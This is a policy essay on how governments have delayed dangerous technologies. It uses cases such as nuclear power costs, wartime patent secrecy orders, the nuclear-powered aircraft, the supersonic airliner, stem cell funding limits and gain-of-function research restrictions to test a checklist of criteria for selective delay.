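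Those machines can also lower the cost of other projects. A laboratory working on something dangerous can buy the same sequencer as a hospital, at a price that fell because of demand from hospitals and drug companies. The dangerous project then becomes cheaper without anyone having worked on it. Artificial intelligence may lower the cost of research in many fields at once.

How much a policy can slow the fall in cost depends on how much of the fall comes from work on the technology itself and how much from shared tools. In the $5 million example, costs fall by 20 per cent a year. If shared tools alone would lower them by 5 per cent a year, stopping all work on the technology would lengthen the window from 21 years to 90. If shared tools alone would lower them by 15 per cent, it would lengthen the window only to 28 years. A selective policy can't do much about shared tools, because slowing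 their progress would also hold back medicine and other research.

### Why nuclear power stayed expensive

Nuclear power seems to have lost much of the cost reduction that usually comes with experience. According to AI Impacts, each doubling of total nuclear capacity at first cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction, as in many other industries. Around 1970, regulation and public opposition began to make plants more expensive to build. Utilities therefore built fewer, and engineers tried out fewer designs on a small scale, so they learned more slowly how to build plants cheaply and safely. In many places nuclear power still can't compete with other sources, so utilities have little reason to order the plants that would bring the cost down.

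AI Impacts says that safety oversight has made American nuclear plants ten times more expensive to build. People disagree about how much of the increase regulation caused. Lost learning alone cannot explain the increase, because it would stop costs from falling but would not raise them. Other commonly proposed causes include larger and more complicated reactors, design changes during construction, and the high interest rates of the 1970s and 1980s. These causes are difficult to separate because, for example, a new safety rule can force a builder to redesign a half-finished plant and pay interest on the loan for several more years.

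Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. South Korea builds reactors much more cheaply than the United States, but it has also built similar ones repeatedly, so its advantage may come from practice as much as from its rules. The AI Impacts author also calls public support for the current safety regime "gravely mistaken", so the tenfold figure is best read as one side's estimate.

Restrictions on building reactors helped keep nuclear power expensive for decades, even though it had paying customers. For selective delay, that matters more than the exact share of the cost that was due to restrictions. The restrictions probably worked partly because engineers learn about reactors mainly by building them. Where researchers can learn from cheap experiments or simulations, restricting full-scale use would do less to keep costs up.

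### Secrecy orders

Governments can also try to keep copying expensive by hiding how the first team succeeded. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US patent office can suspend a patent application and order the applicant to keep the invention secret if disclosure might endanger national security. The order lasts a year, but the agency that requested it can renew it, and the applicant can appeal. Sandberg's example is SILEX, a laser enrichment method. Such orders are rare. Between 2005 and 2015, the office issued about one for every 5,000 applications it received (1,171 orders and 5.8 million applications).

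During the Second World War the US patent office issued far more secrecy orders, under a 1940 law that offered no appeal and set no expiry date. An inventor who broke an order risked two years in prison. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied more than 11,000 wartime orders, which covered about one in 25 patent applications, for inventions ranging from radar to synthetic rubber. The office lifted nearly all of the orders at once, at the end of November 1945. Inventions from 1940 had therefore usually been secret for years and those from 1945 for only a few months, so Gross could compare the effects of long and short secrecy.

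A secrecy order doubled the wait for a patent on applications from 1940 and 1941, adding about two and a half years. It also held back inventions that would have built on the secret ones. Gross compared how often later patents cited each secret patent with how often they cited other patents from the same field and year. By this measure, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to attract a citation than those from 1940. The difference appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years later, and then faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost, but that inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

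Gross found this effect among firms outside the government's wartime research programme but not among its contractors, who could ask for permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers.

Some firms were affected for much longer. When a larger share of a firm's wartime patent applications in a field became secret, the firm was less likely to patent in that field afterwards, until at least 1960. The effect was strongest for small firms and those without government research contracts. Patent records can't show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. Gross suspects that they cut back on research, because small firms reacted more even though large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets.

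Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched five editions of the catalogue of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

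The orders also worked as the government intended. Words from the titles of secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended.

The measurements suggest that secrecy delayed related work by a few years, roughly as long as the secrecy lasted. That is a respectable result for a cheap policy, although it comes from a wartime economy in which the government also censored much else. The policy has two weaknesses as a way to delay a dangerous technology. It affects only inventors who apply for a patent, and it does not stop the government from developing the invention itself. The wartime law even encouraged inventors to offer their secret inventions to the government.

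### Patent licences

Patent holders can make some uses of a technology more expensive without government help. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, holds important patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. When it licensed the tool to the agricultural company Monsanto in 2016, it barred the company from using CRISPR to make gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, or seeds that grow into sterile plants. A company that ignored such terms could lose its licence and face a lawsuit, which adds to the expected cost of the forbidden work.

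Licences of this kind are quick to write and can be very specific. But they deter only people who need a licence or fear a lawsuit, and only in countries where the patent is valid. A rival with its own patents may offer easier terms. Patents also expire, normally 20 years after filing, so a licence can't maintain a long delay. It is unclear whether these restrictions have delayed anything that a company seriously wanted to do.

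### The export controls on encryption

In the 1990s the US government, worried about criminals and national security, tried to limit the spread of strong encryption by restricting exports. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Sandberg counts this among the less successful attempts at control, because algorithms and computer code were easy to move and online commerce was growing. In the best-known case, supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The government largely gave up the controls in 2000.

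Strong encryption took mathematicians and programmers years of skilled work to create, but the controls came after they had finished. By then anyone with a computer could afford a copy, so expense was no longer causing a delay that policy could extend. Export controls on advanced chips at least restrict a physical product, which buyers cannot download.

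## A checklist of criteria, tested on past cases

Other bans have failed for much the same reasons as the export controls on encryption. After reviewing many bans, Sandberg concludes that one can work when:

- the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious
- nobody wants it, or only a few people do
- there is a single point of decision and enforcement.

Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology in small, cheap facilities that are hard to monitor, when they have strong incentives to get it, and when there are many regulators, developers or customers.

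Meeting just one criterion can make a technology easier to slow. Online gambling is popular and a website costs little to run, but in 2006 the United States stopped its banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Gamblers could still get round the law, but Sandberg credits the law with preventing the growth of an online gambling market aimed at Americans.

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey by Matthijs Maas, goes beyond bans to include technologies that inventors neglected and projects that governments dropped of their own accord. Its examples include mechanised sawmills, which the English left alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and OGAS, an early Soviet version of the internet that a committee cancelled. Another is a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times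 as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States have undertaken or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

Maas thinks several features made it easier for a country to hold back without an agreement. The technology would have taken a long time to develop, its payoff was uncertain, nobody could profit from a partial version, a single institution firmly controlled the work, and the public was averse to it.

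### The checklist

The two sets of conditions overlap, since a project controlled by a single institution also has a single point of decision. Public aversion can count under demand, because it reduces what a developer expects to gain. Three more criteria are useful for a government that wants to cause delay: whether the work depends on public money, whether people can get the same benefit another way, and whether a rule can separate the work from research that people want.

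| Criterion | Evidence that a technology meets it |
|---|---|
| Costly, visible facilities | Nobody has managed the key steps with ordinary laboratory equipment, and outsiders could find the sites |
| Little demand | There are no advance orders or military requirements, and even the most willing backer would gain less than the cost |
| One organisation can stop the work | If it withdrew, nobody else would have the money, staff and parts to continue |
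| Long road to an uncertain payoff | Independent experts expect it to take decades, and disagree about whether it will work |
| No saleable intermediate product | No customer would pay for any stage before the last, and no company earns money from a partial version |
| Dependence on public money | Accounts show that governments pay for most of the work, and private funders have not replaced grants that ended |
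| Available substitutes | People who want the benefit already get it in another way, at a similar price and quality |
| Separable from wanted research | Specialists who sort real project descriptions agree on which ones a rule would cover, and few of those are useful for anything else |

This evidence must predate the outcome, because anyone who infers low demand from a technology's absence will always seem to be right.

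Some of the criteria can mislead. Public money makes a project easy to cancel, but it may also be a sign that an army badly wants the result. Substitutes reduce demand for a dangerous technology, but they may be dangerous too. Separability matters partly because scientists who would otherwise have ignored a rule will oppose it if it also restricts useful work.

### Six past cases

The table applies the checklist to three technologies that people kept using despite restrictions and three that governments abandoned. "Yes" means the criterion favoured delay. The scores are rough judgements made with hindsight.

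| Criterion | Margarine | Recreational drugs | File sharing | Nuclear-powered aircraft | Radiological weapons | Nuclear ramjet missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly, visible facilities | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Little demand | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| One organisation can stop it | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Long, uncertain road | No | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
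| No intermediate product | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public money | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substitutes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separable | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban. Dairy farmers could count those 63 years as a success, but margarine already existed, and a Canadian law could not stop manufacturers elsewhere from making and improving it.

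According to Sandberg, criminals have adapted to drug prohibition by finding new ways to make fentanyl and inventing designer drugs that the law does not yet cover. Years of prosecution around the world also failed to remove file-sharing technology. Innovation in file sharing does seem to have slowed more recently, but Sandberg attributes this to competition from cheap and convenient streaming, which would mean that a substitute slowed it when lawsuits had not.

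### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The United States began work on a nuclear-powered aircraft in 1946. A reactor could keep a bomber in the air far longer than a tank of fuel could, so the bomber could take off from deep inside the country, reach any target in the world by a roundabout route and fly home. According to *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a 1948 study predicted that such an aircraft would take 15 to 20 years to develop and cost $2 billion.

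The congressional auditor GAO (then the General Accounting Office) later traced the programme's history. The early plan was to fly by 1956 or 1957. In April 1953 the National Security Council decided that national defence did not require the existing programme, and the government severely cut the programme's budget. But by December the Air Force was pressing for an intercontinental bomber as a top-priority requirement, and in 1955 it asked for nuclear-powered bombers to be in service by 1963. That plan ended in 1956, and another, for an aircraft that would stay in the air and launch missiles, ended in 1959.

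By then the military could no longer explain what the aircraft was for. The Joint Chiefs of Staff saw considerable potential in it but told the Defense Department that they could not establish a military requirement or specify a weapon. The department's research director thought it could not be useful before about 1970. After 13 years, the programme was still at least four years from an engine that could "just barely fly". Its supporters in Congress wanted an early flight anyway, partly to raise the world's confidence in American science.

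President Kennedy proposed ending the programme on 28 March 1961. He told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect and that the first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. Nobody had built a prototype, although the government had already spent $1.04 billion by GAO's count. About half of that came from the Air Force and nearly all the rest from the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the reactor. The money spent and the money still needed came to roughly what the 1948 study had predicted.

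Contractors had more than 7,000 people working on the nuclear aircraft programme when it ended. Time's *Grounded by the Budget* describes "howls of consternation" from manufacturers, but they had no other customer for a flying reactor. Kennedy dropped the aircraft but kept the research on high-temperature materials and high-performance reactors, which had other uses, so the two were fairly easy to separate.

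The programme's long survival suggests that dependence on public money does not by itself make a technology easy to stop. The government paid for everything, and its most senior security officials rejected the existing programme in 1953, but the work continued for another eight years because the Air Force still wanted it.

### Nuclear ramjets and radiological weapons

Project Pluto was a plan for a low-flying missile with a nuclear ramjet, an engine that takes in air at high speed, heats it in a reactor and forces it out of the back. The engine worked, running at full power for five minutes in 1964, according to the Nevada National Security Site (2023), where it was tested. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission cancelled the project on 1 July that year, after spending $260 million over seven years. Air Force Magazine (1964) put the cost of flight tests at another $200 million to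 $500 million.

The missile would have deafened and irradiated people along its route, including people in allied countries, before it dropped any bombs. The Air Force also had ballistic missiles that could do the same job. *Project Pluto*, a history of the missile, adds that no defence of the time could stop a ballistic missile, and that officials considered Pluto too provocative. Danger therefore played a larger part in this cancellation than in the aircraft's. But the ballistic missiles were also nuclear weapons, so cancelling Pluto did little to reduce the danger of nuclear war.

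Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Meyer, Bidgood and Potter (2020) compared the American and Soviet programmes in *Death Dust*, and a later book of the same name by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues added Britain, Egypt and Iraq. An American government report in May 1941 listed radiological weapons ahead of submarine engines and atomic bombs among the military uses of nuclear fission.

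The US Army tested radiological bombs in Utah from 1949 to 1952 and wanted to move on to much larger ones, but the programme's 1954 budget was cut from a planned $4.33 million to $222,000. *Death Dust*, Kaplan's interview with the three researchers who wrote the 2020 article, partly blames the choice of material, radioactive tantalum. The army had no dedicated plant to produce it, because the government gave priority to plutonium for nuclear bombs. American intelligence also knew little about the Soviet programme, so the need for an American one seemed less urgent.

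The Soviet programme lasted for about ten years from 1947. It lost out to chemical and nuclear weapons, as the American one had, and its senior advocates were gone by 1958. Potter and colleagues think that worries about health and safety also contributed, but less. Information about the American programme had encouraged the Soviet one, which ended partly because the American one did. When rivals pursue a weapon mainly because they fear each other's programmes, one country's decision to stop can therefore lead others to stop.

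There is no evidence that any country has ever deployed a radiological weapon, although Iraq tested three prototypes in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted a treaty to prohibit these weapons but failed to get it adopted, so the restraint did not depend on a ban.

### How far the cases support the checklist

The scores separate the two groups almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence for the checklist. The three failures were products that millions of consumers wanted, and the three abandoned technologies were government military projects. The groups differ on nearly every criterion, so nobody can tell from these cases which criteria mattered. The abandoned projects also ended because their sponsors lost interest, and it is easier for a sponsor to stop a project than for someone else to make them stop.

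The Manhattan Project is a harder test. In 1942 it met five of the eight criteria: it needed enormous plants, it depended on public money, it belonged to one government, nobody knew whether it would succeed, and there was nothing to sell along the way. Yet the United States had a bomb three years later. Criteria such as cost and public funding show that a technology's owner could easily stop it, but not that the owner will want to. An analyst should therefore start with demand rather than add up the scores as if every criterion counted equally.

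Nobody chose the cases at random, either. Sandberg and Maas each drew their conditions from the examples they had collected, so those examples cannot serve as an independent test. A better test would start with a list of technologies discussed in, say, 1950. Researchers who did not know what became of each one would score it from documents of the time, then compare the scores with the outcomes.

The hardest problem is measuring how long a policy delayed a technology. Nobody can observe when the technology would have arrived without the policy, and if it still hasn't been built, its actual arrival date is unknown too. If a nuclear-powered bomber would otherwise have entered service in 1970, the 1961 decision to cancel the program has delayed it by more than 55 years. But if the next president would have cancelled it anyway, the decision only saved money.

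Other countries offer a partial check, because an American budget decision doesn't bind them. No air force has a nuclear-powered bomber, which suggests that the aircraft was simply a poor idea. Other abandoned technologies seem to keep enough appeal for someone to return to them. Russia announced a nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2018, more than half a century after Pluto ended. According to Potter and colleagues, Russian officials have also shown interest in a giant nuclear-powered torpedo with a radioactive payload.

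Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* reaches a compatible conclusion from research on innovation. Policy can probably have a large effect on the timing, order and details of technologies, but the major kinds of technology tend to appear eventually. A particular missile is one of these details, so we can learn little from its absence about whether policy could hold back something as broad as genetic engineering.

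### Whether restraint is more common than it looks

Maas argues that people underestimate how often societies have held back from developing a technology. People remember the dangerous weapons that states built and the arms control agreements that failed, but few know about the weapons that nobody built. Some proposals left no public record at all. When historians do find an abandoned project, they may wrongly assume that it was never feasible and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

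The history of radiological weapons supports the point about records. Potter and colleagues found that scholars had largely ignored the national programmes. The British archives closed the relevant files in 2018 and reopened them two years later, without explaining either decision. Some international inspectors who had worked in Iraq, including very senior ones, knew little about its radiological programme or remembered it poorly.

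However, engineers probably dropped many of the forgotten projects because they were expensive or didn't work, and finding more of those would not show that societies are good at restraint. The known cases are open to the same objection. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better suited to touring, but the batteries of the time gave electric cars a short range, which made them poorly suited to touring. Maas also says that worries about risk helped to end the nuclear-powered aircraft, whereas Kennedy's message mentions only its cost and doubtful usefulness.

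Poor performance and restraint overlap as explanations, because a technology that loses its funding also stops improving. Maas suggests that neural networks, the basis of modern AI, may have lost decades of progress this way while money and attention went to a rival approach. Poor performance in the year of cancellation is therefore only moderate evidence that a technology would have kept performing poorly.

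Maas accepts that motives are often hard to establish and finds genuine concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases. The argument about undercounting is a good reason to doubt that every powerful technology gets built, but a much weaker reason to think that fear of harm has often stopped one. This matters less for selective delay than it might seem, because the strategy is to find technologies with poor prospects and try to keep them that way.

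### Atomically precise manufacturing

Atomically precise manufacturing would build objects by putting atoms or molecules in exact positions. Bostrom's self-copying nanobot is an extreme example of what it might build, and a general-purpose version might make a vast range of ordinary goods very cheaply. Researchers can already move single atoms with special microscopes, but scientists have long disagreed about whether the general-purpose version is possible. AI Impacts lists nanotechnology as a possible case of people forgoing a technology despite strong incentives, but has not investigated it.

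Its score depends heavily on when one asks.

| Criterion | Today | Close to a working system |
|---|---|---|
| Costly, visible facilities | Partly | Possibly not |
| Little demand | Yes | No |
| One organisation can stop it | No | No |
| Long, uncertain road | Yes | No |
| No intermediate product | Partly | No |
| Public money | Partly | No |
| Substitutes | Yes | Partly |
| Separable | Partly | Yes |

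Today a company that wants tiny components can use ordinary chemistry or chipmaking, so it has little reason to fund decades of uncertain research. The research is hard to separate from other science because it draws on microscopy, chemistry and protein design. Separating it would become easier once someone was assembling a machine meant to build other machines, but by then the builder would probably have the backing of investors and perhaps a military.

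The expected profit would rise steeply as success became closer and more likely. Suppose success would let a firm keep gains worth $1 trillion, and the firm discounts at 10 per cent a year. If success is 40 years away and has a 1 per cent chance, the prospect is worth about $220 million today, before any costs. If it is 10 years away and has a 20 per cent chance, the prospect is worth about $77 billion, or 350 times as much. A policy strong enough at the start could therefore be far too weak by the end, even if nobody relaxes it.

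Progress might also speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that AI could help create, and argues that AI may compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that rate, 40 years of development would take four. But the paper expects faster progress in fields that can rely on simulation than in those that need slow or expensive experiments, and nanotechnology needs both. AI might design molecular machines quickly, but somebody would still have to build and test the first ones in a laboratory.

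## Withholding public research money

Governments ended the nuclear-powered aircraft and Project Pluto by withdrawing their funding. They can slow other people's research in the same way. A university laboratory that wants to study something with no commercial value usually needs a public grant. If the government declines to fund it, the work shrinks or stops without a ban.

Withholding research money is much easier for a government than enforcing a ban. To enforce a ban, it has to define an offence, look for people who commit it and take them to court. A funding agency already reads every proposal before it pays, so it only has to turn some of them down. But withholding money is weaker than a ban because anyone else can still fund the research.

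### How much work stops

Scientists who lose a grant can switch to another subject, find another funder, or work with colleagues in a country that still pays. Suppose that a field advances in proportion to the money spent on it. The government normally pays a share g of the total and withdraws for L years, and other funders replace a fraction R of the missing money. The field then falls behind by

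delay = L × g × (1 − R)

If the government pays 80 per cent of a field's research funding and withdraws for ten years, the field loses eight years of work if nobody replaces the money, four years if other funders replace half of it, and about ten months if they replace nine-tenths. The withdrawal can even speed the field up, if it provokes others into giving more than the government would have.

Foreign money counts towards the worldwide R, but it may do little for laboratories in the country that withdrew its funding. For a dangerous technology, the worldwide figure usually matters more, because a pathogen that escapes from a foreign laboratory can cross borders.

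The formula suits research that many laboratories do in small pieces. It doesn't work for a project that needs one very large sum, such as developing an airliner, because a company can't produce a usable fraction of the aircraft with a fraction of the money. Withdrawing public money can stop such a project completely. The formula also leaves out the work of rebuilding skills when funding returns if scientists have left the field for good.

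### The American supersonic airliner

In June 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner. Britain and France were already developing Concorde, and Pan American had just taken options on six. Kennedy told Congress that the American aircraft would cost no more than $1 billion over six years, of which the government would pay at most $750 million, according to Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast*. Industry would not have gone ahead alone. The Stanford Research Institute, which supplied Kennedy's market estimates, had concluded that the project had no economic justification.

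*The Supersonic Transport*, a history written in the 1970s, lists three possible reasons to stop that Kennedy named at the outset. Engineers might fail to solve the technical problems, the aircraft might lose money, and its sonic booms might disturb the public too much. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people hear as an explosive bang in a strip tens of miles wide along the whole route.

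All three dangers materialised. Boeing won the contract with a design whose wings could swing back in flight, then admitted that the machinery was too heavy. Rather than cancel the project, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted a 750,000-pound aircraft, more than twice the original weight limit. The larger aircraft would also have been louder, with an expected sonic boom of 2 pounds per square foot at cruising speed, above Kennedy's limit of 1.5. In 1964 the FAA had subjected Oklahoma City to booms averaging 1.3 pounds per square foot, eight times a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and about a quarter of the residents polled did not think they could learn to live with the noise.

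President Nixon commissioned two reviews in 1969. Both were unfavourable, and one recommended that the government withdraw its support. Nixon carried on because he wanted the country to keep its lead in air transport. Congress had always approved the money by wide margins, partly because the two senators from Boeing's home state chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars in funding for other people's projects.

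Opponents broke this arrangement by making the aircraft a national issue. William Shurcliff, a Harvard physicist, ran the 4,000-member Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in his spare time. Fifteen prominent economists who agreed on little else, including Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against the project. When the government sent each member of Congress a map of the contracts their state could expect, the economist George Eads drew one showing that nearly every state would pay more in taxes than it received.

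In 1970 the House of Representatives approved SST funding by only four votes, and the Senate rejected it in December. In March 1971 the House voted 215 to 204 to stop the funding, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46, as The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* reported. The House voted 201 to 195 in May to continue the funding, but the Senate struck out the $85.3 million a week later, according to Voteview's database of congressional votes (*92nd Congress > House > Vote 51* and *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*).

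The government had spent nearly $1 billion on the project. *The Supersonic Transport* attributes the final votes mainly to spending priorities. Noise and pollution had brought the aircraft to the public's attention, but Congress was short of money, and experts had testified that the aircraft was premature and would barely cover its costs. The votes were close, and the Senate would have continued the project if three senators had changed sides in March.

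After Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner, no private investor took it over, so the project did depend on public money. But Congress could not stop Britain and France from spending their taxpayers' money on Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 to 2003. The cut therefore ended the American project but did not delay the start of supersonic passenger service.

### From lost subsidy to a ban over land

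In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. According to its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency wanted to protect people from sonic booms and did not object to speed itself. Researchers at the time could not identify a boom level that the public would accept.

The ban probably discouraged private developers in a way that ending the subsidy could not, because it removed every route across the country from the market for a supersonic airliner. It is hard to say how many years of delay the ban caused, because a supersonic airliner would have been expensive to run even without it. The Boeing design would have burned about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a jumbo jet. Concorde was allowed to cross the Atlantic at full speed, but only the British and French national airlines bought it.

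On 6 June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, gives the deadline as 3 December 2025, which the agency missed. In July 2026 the FAA proposed a rule that would allow any speed as long as the boom at ground level stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, less than a tenth of the level of the booms over Oklahoma City. An aircraft might meet this limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound, so that the atmosphere bends the shock wave upwards before it reaches the ground.

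The FAA took public comments until 17 August. The House had passed a bill in March to force the change, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. In late 2026 the old ban apparently still applied, with final noise standards due by June 2027. Even if the new rule takes effect, an airliner as loud as Boeing's will remain illegal over land, so the public will keep most of the protection it gained in 1973.

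Private investors are now funding supersonic aircraft as well. Boom Supersonic announced in *Boom Year in Review 2025* that it had raised $300 million, and that a builder of AI data centres had ordered 29 of its power turbines for $1.25 billion. The turbines share technology with the engine of its planned airliner. Boom says that the investment and the turbine sales together fully cover the airliner's development, though this is the company's own forecast for an aircraft it has yet to build. The turbine is a good example of an intermediate product, because nobody assessing the market for supersonic travel in 1971 would have thought to include computers' demand for electricity.

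### The limits on embryonic stem cells

Research on human embryonic stem cells was spread over many laboratories, each of which could seek its own funding, whereas the supersonic airliner was a single project with one main payer. These stem cells can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body, so researchers hoped to use them to repair damaged tissue. Obtaining them meant destroying a human embryo, which many people considered wrong.

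Since the mid-1990s Congress had attached a condition to the budget that barred federal money for research that created or destroyed embryos (it later restricted embryo editing the same way). James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin therefore used money from the company Geron when it first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Under President Clinton, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, prepared to pay for work on cells that other people had already extracted. President Bush put those plans on hold, and in August 2001 he allowed federal funding only for cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) that already existed. Sandberg puts their number at 61.

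Scientists could still work on newer stem cell lines with private money, but they had to raise it and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, who studied how stem cells turn into brain cells, said that the extra work was taking resources from other things and that he was limiting his effort in the field.

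### Measuring the shortfall

The policy took effect on a known date, in one country and one narrow field, which makes it a useful natural experiment. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) used it in *Growing Stem Cells* to estimate how much American research the funding limits prevented.

They took the most important pre-policy papers on human embryonic stem cells from a June 2001 NIH report. They then counted the later papers that cited any of these, assuming that anyone building on this work would cite at least one. For comparison, they mainly used papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. It was also a recent breakthrough in biology, but the policy did not affect it.

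Furman and colleagues compared the change in American stem cell citations after 2001 with the changes abroad and in the comparison field. This helped separate the policy's effect from the growth of stem cell research and the spread of science to more countries. Suppose American researchers published 100 papers a year citing the core work before the policy, and the other trends imply that the number would have doubled to 200 without it. If they published only 125, the shortfall is 37.5 per cent.

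The actual estimate was close to that made-up figure, with American output 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level after the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American researchers largely caught up between 2004 and 2007.

The estimate has some weaknesses. Citations are a noisy measure of research, and some scientists may have cited more cautiously to avoid attention from their funders. Papers from 2001 and 2002 also report experiments that began before the announcement. If scientists were already holding back during the disputed 2000 election and the uncertain months that followed, part of the early shortfall reflects fear of the policy more than the policy itself. This distinction hardly matters for selective delay, because a credible threat to withdraw money also slows work.

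The federal government had paid for almost none of this research before 2001, so Bush's decision released some money as well as withholding some. The shortfall is the gap between the actual level of American stem cell research and the level expected if it had followed the other trends.

By a rough estimate, American researchers lost a little under a year of expected output if the shortfall lasted only until the end of 2003, and about two and a half years if it averaged 35 to 40 per cent until the end of 2007. The delay for the world was shorter, because laboratories in Britain, Israel, Australia and elsewhere kept working.

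### Who replaced the money

Scientists at elite American universities recovered almost completely, while those at other institutions did not. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues were also less affected than those by Americans alone. Furman and colleagues, who also interviewed researchers, conclude that the elite universities found other money and that some scientists kept contributing through partners in countries with looser rules.

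This pattern weakens the case for trying to delay a dangerous technology by withholding grants. The leading laboratories are the most likely to make a breakthrough and the best at finding another funder. A funding limit may therefore remove a large part of a field's total output but do little to postpone its most important result.

Sandberg notes that some American states also offered money, partly to stop the research from moving overseas. California's voters approved $3 billion in 2004. Science 2.0's *The Academic Biomedical Workforce Is Aging And It Will Affect Academic Funding*, a hostile account, describes this as a rush to spend taxpayers' money by opponents who had wrongly called Bush's limit a ban. The federal refusal had provoked a very large commitment from a state, which is how R could exceed 1. But lawsuits prevented California from selling most of the bonds until 2007, so the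 money cannot explain much of a recovery that began in 2004.

Furman and colleagues expect scientists to get around a funding limit most often when the field is exciting, other money is available and most researchers disagree with the reason for the limit. Stem cell research met all three conditions. It promised treatments for common diseases, so patients, companies and rich donors had reasons to pay. The limit might have lasted much longer in a field without such supporters.

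### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Some biologists alter viruses or bacteria in ways that could make them more harmful, more contagious or harder to treat. People usually call this gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless work. Hardly anyone can sell the results of these riskier experiments, and the US government has paid for many of them, so they fit the criteria for selective delay far better than stem cell research did.

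In 2011 two laboratories reported that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread between mammals, which started a long dispute. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding such work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but NIH later exempted 10. In December 2017 NIH replaced the pause with a special review of each risky proposal. The other 11 projects therefore lost at most about three years of federal funding.

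In 2021 the US Agency for International Development started DEEP VZN, a five-year, $125 million programme to find unknown viruses in wild animals and work out which might infect people. Supporters hoped it would give early warning of pandemics. Critics replied that collectors might catch a virus in the field, and that a published list of the most threatening viruses would help anyone who wanted to start a pandemic. The agency closed the programme early, in 2023.

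### The case for the research and the case against it

Supporters of this research argue that viruses already undergo such changes in nature. They say scientists can alter a virus in a secure laboratory to learn which changes to look for in wild strains, predict how it may evolve and develop vaccines in advance. The American Society for Microbiology warned that new limits could make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks (Healthcare Purchasing News, *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*). Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) also feared that restricting carefully regulated research would weaken preparation for the next pandemic.

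Opponents think the expected harm is too large. An accident in most laboratories injures a few people at worst, but a contagious virus could spread from one infected worker to the whole world. Published results might also help someone make a weapon. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described the most dangerous work as a significant threat to American lives.

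Much of the disagreement is about how useful the knowledge is. A wild virus may become dangerous by a different route from the one scientists found in the laboratory, and manufacturers can't stockpile vaccines against every possibility. If health agencies would do much the same without the results, the research doesn't justify even a small chance of an accidental pandemic. The argument for the research is strongest where a result would change which vaccine manufacturers make or which strain health agencies monitor, and where no safer experiment could provide that result. Neither side can measure the chance of a catastrophic accident well, because such accidents are rare and laboratories have reasons not to publicise the small ones.

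### The policy since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. NIH told its researchers about the order two days later. In June it issued instructions on terminating or suspending the work, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The administration missed its 2025 deadline for the new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on it, told *Reason* (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

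The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published in July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding work that aims to make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if the result could seriously harm society. Creating mirror organisms counts as dangerous under this definition. Agencies may fund work that only might have such a result, but an independent body must first confirm that the ban doesn't cover it. Purely computational research is mostly exempt, and reviewers can expedite a project's review in an emergency or for national security.

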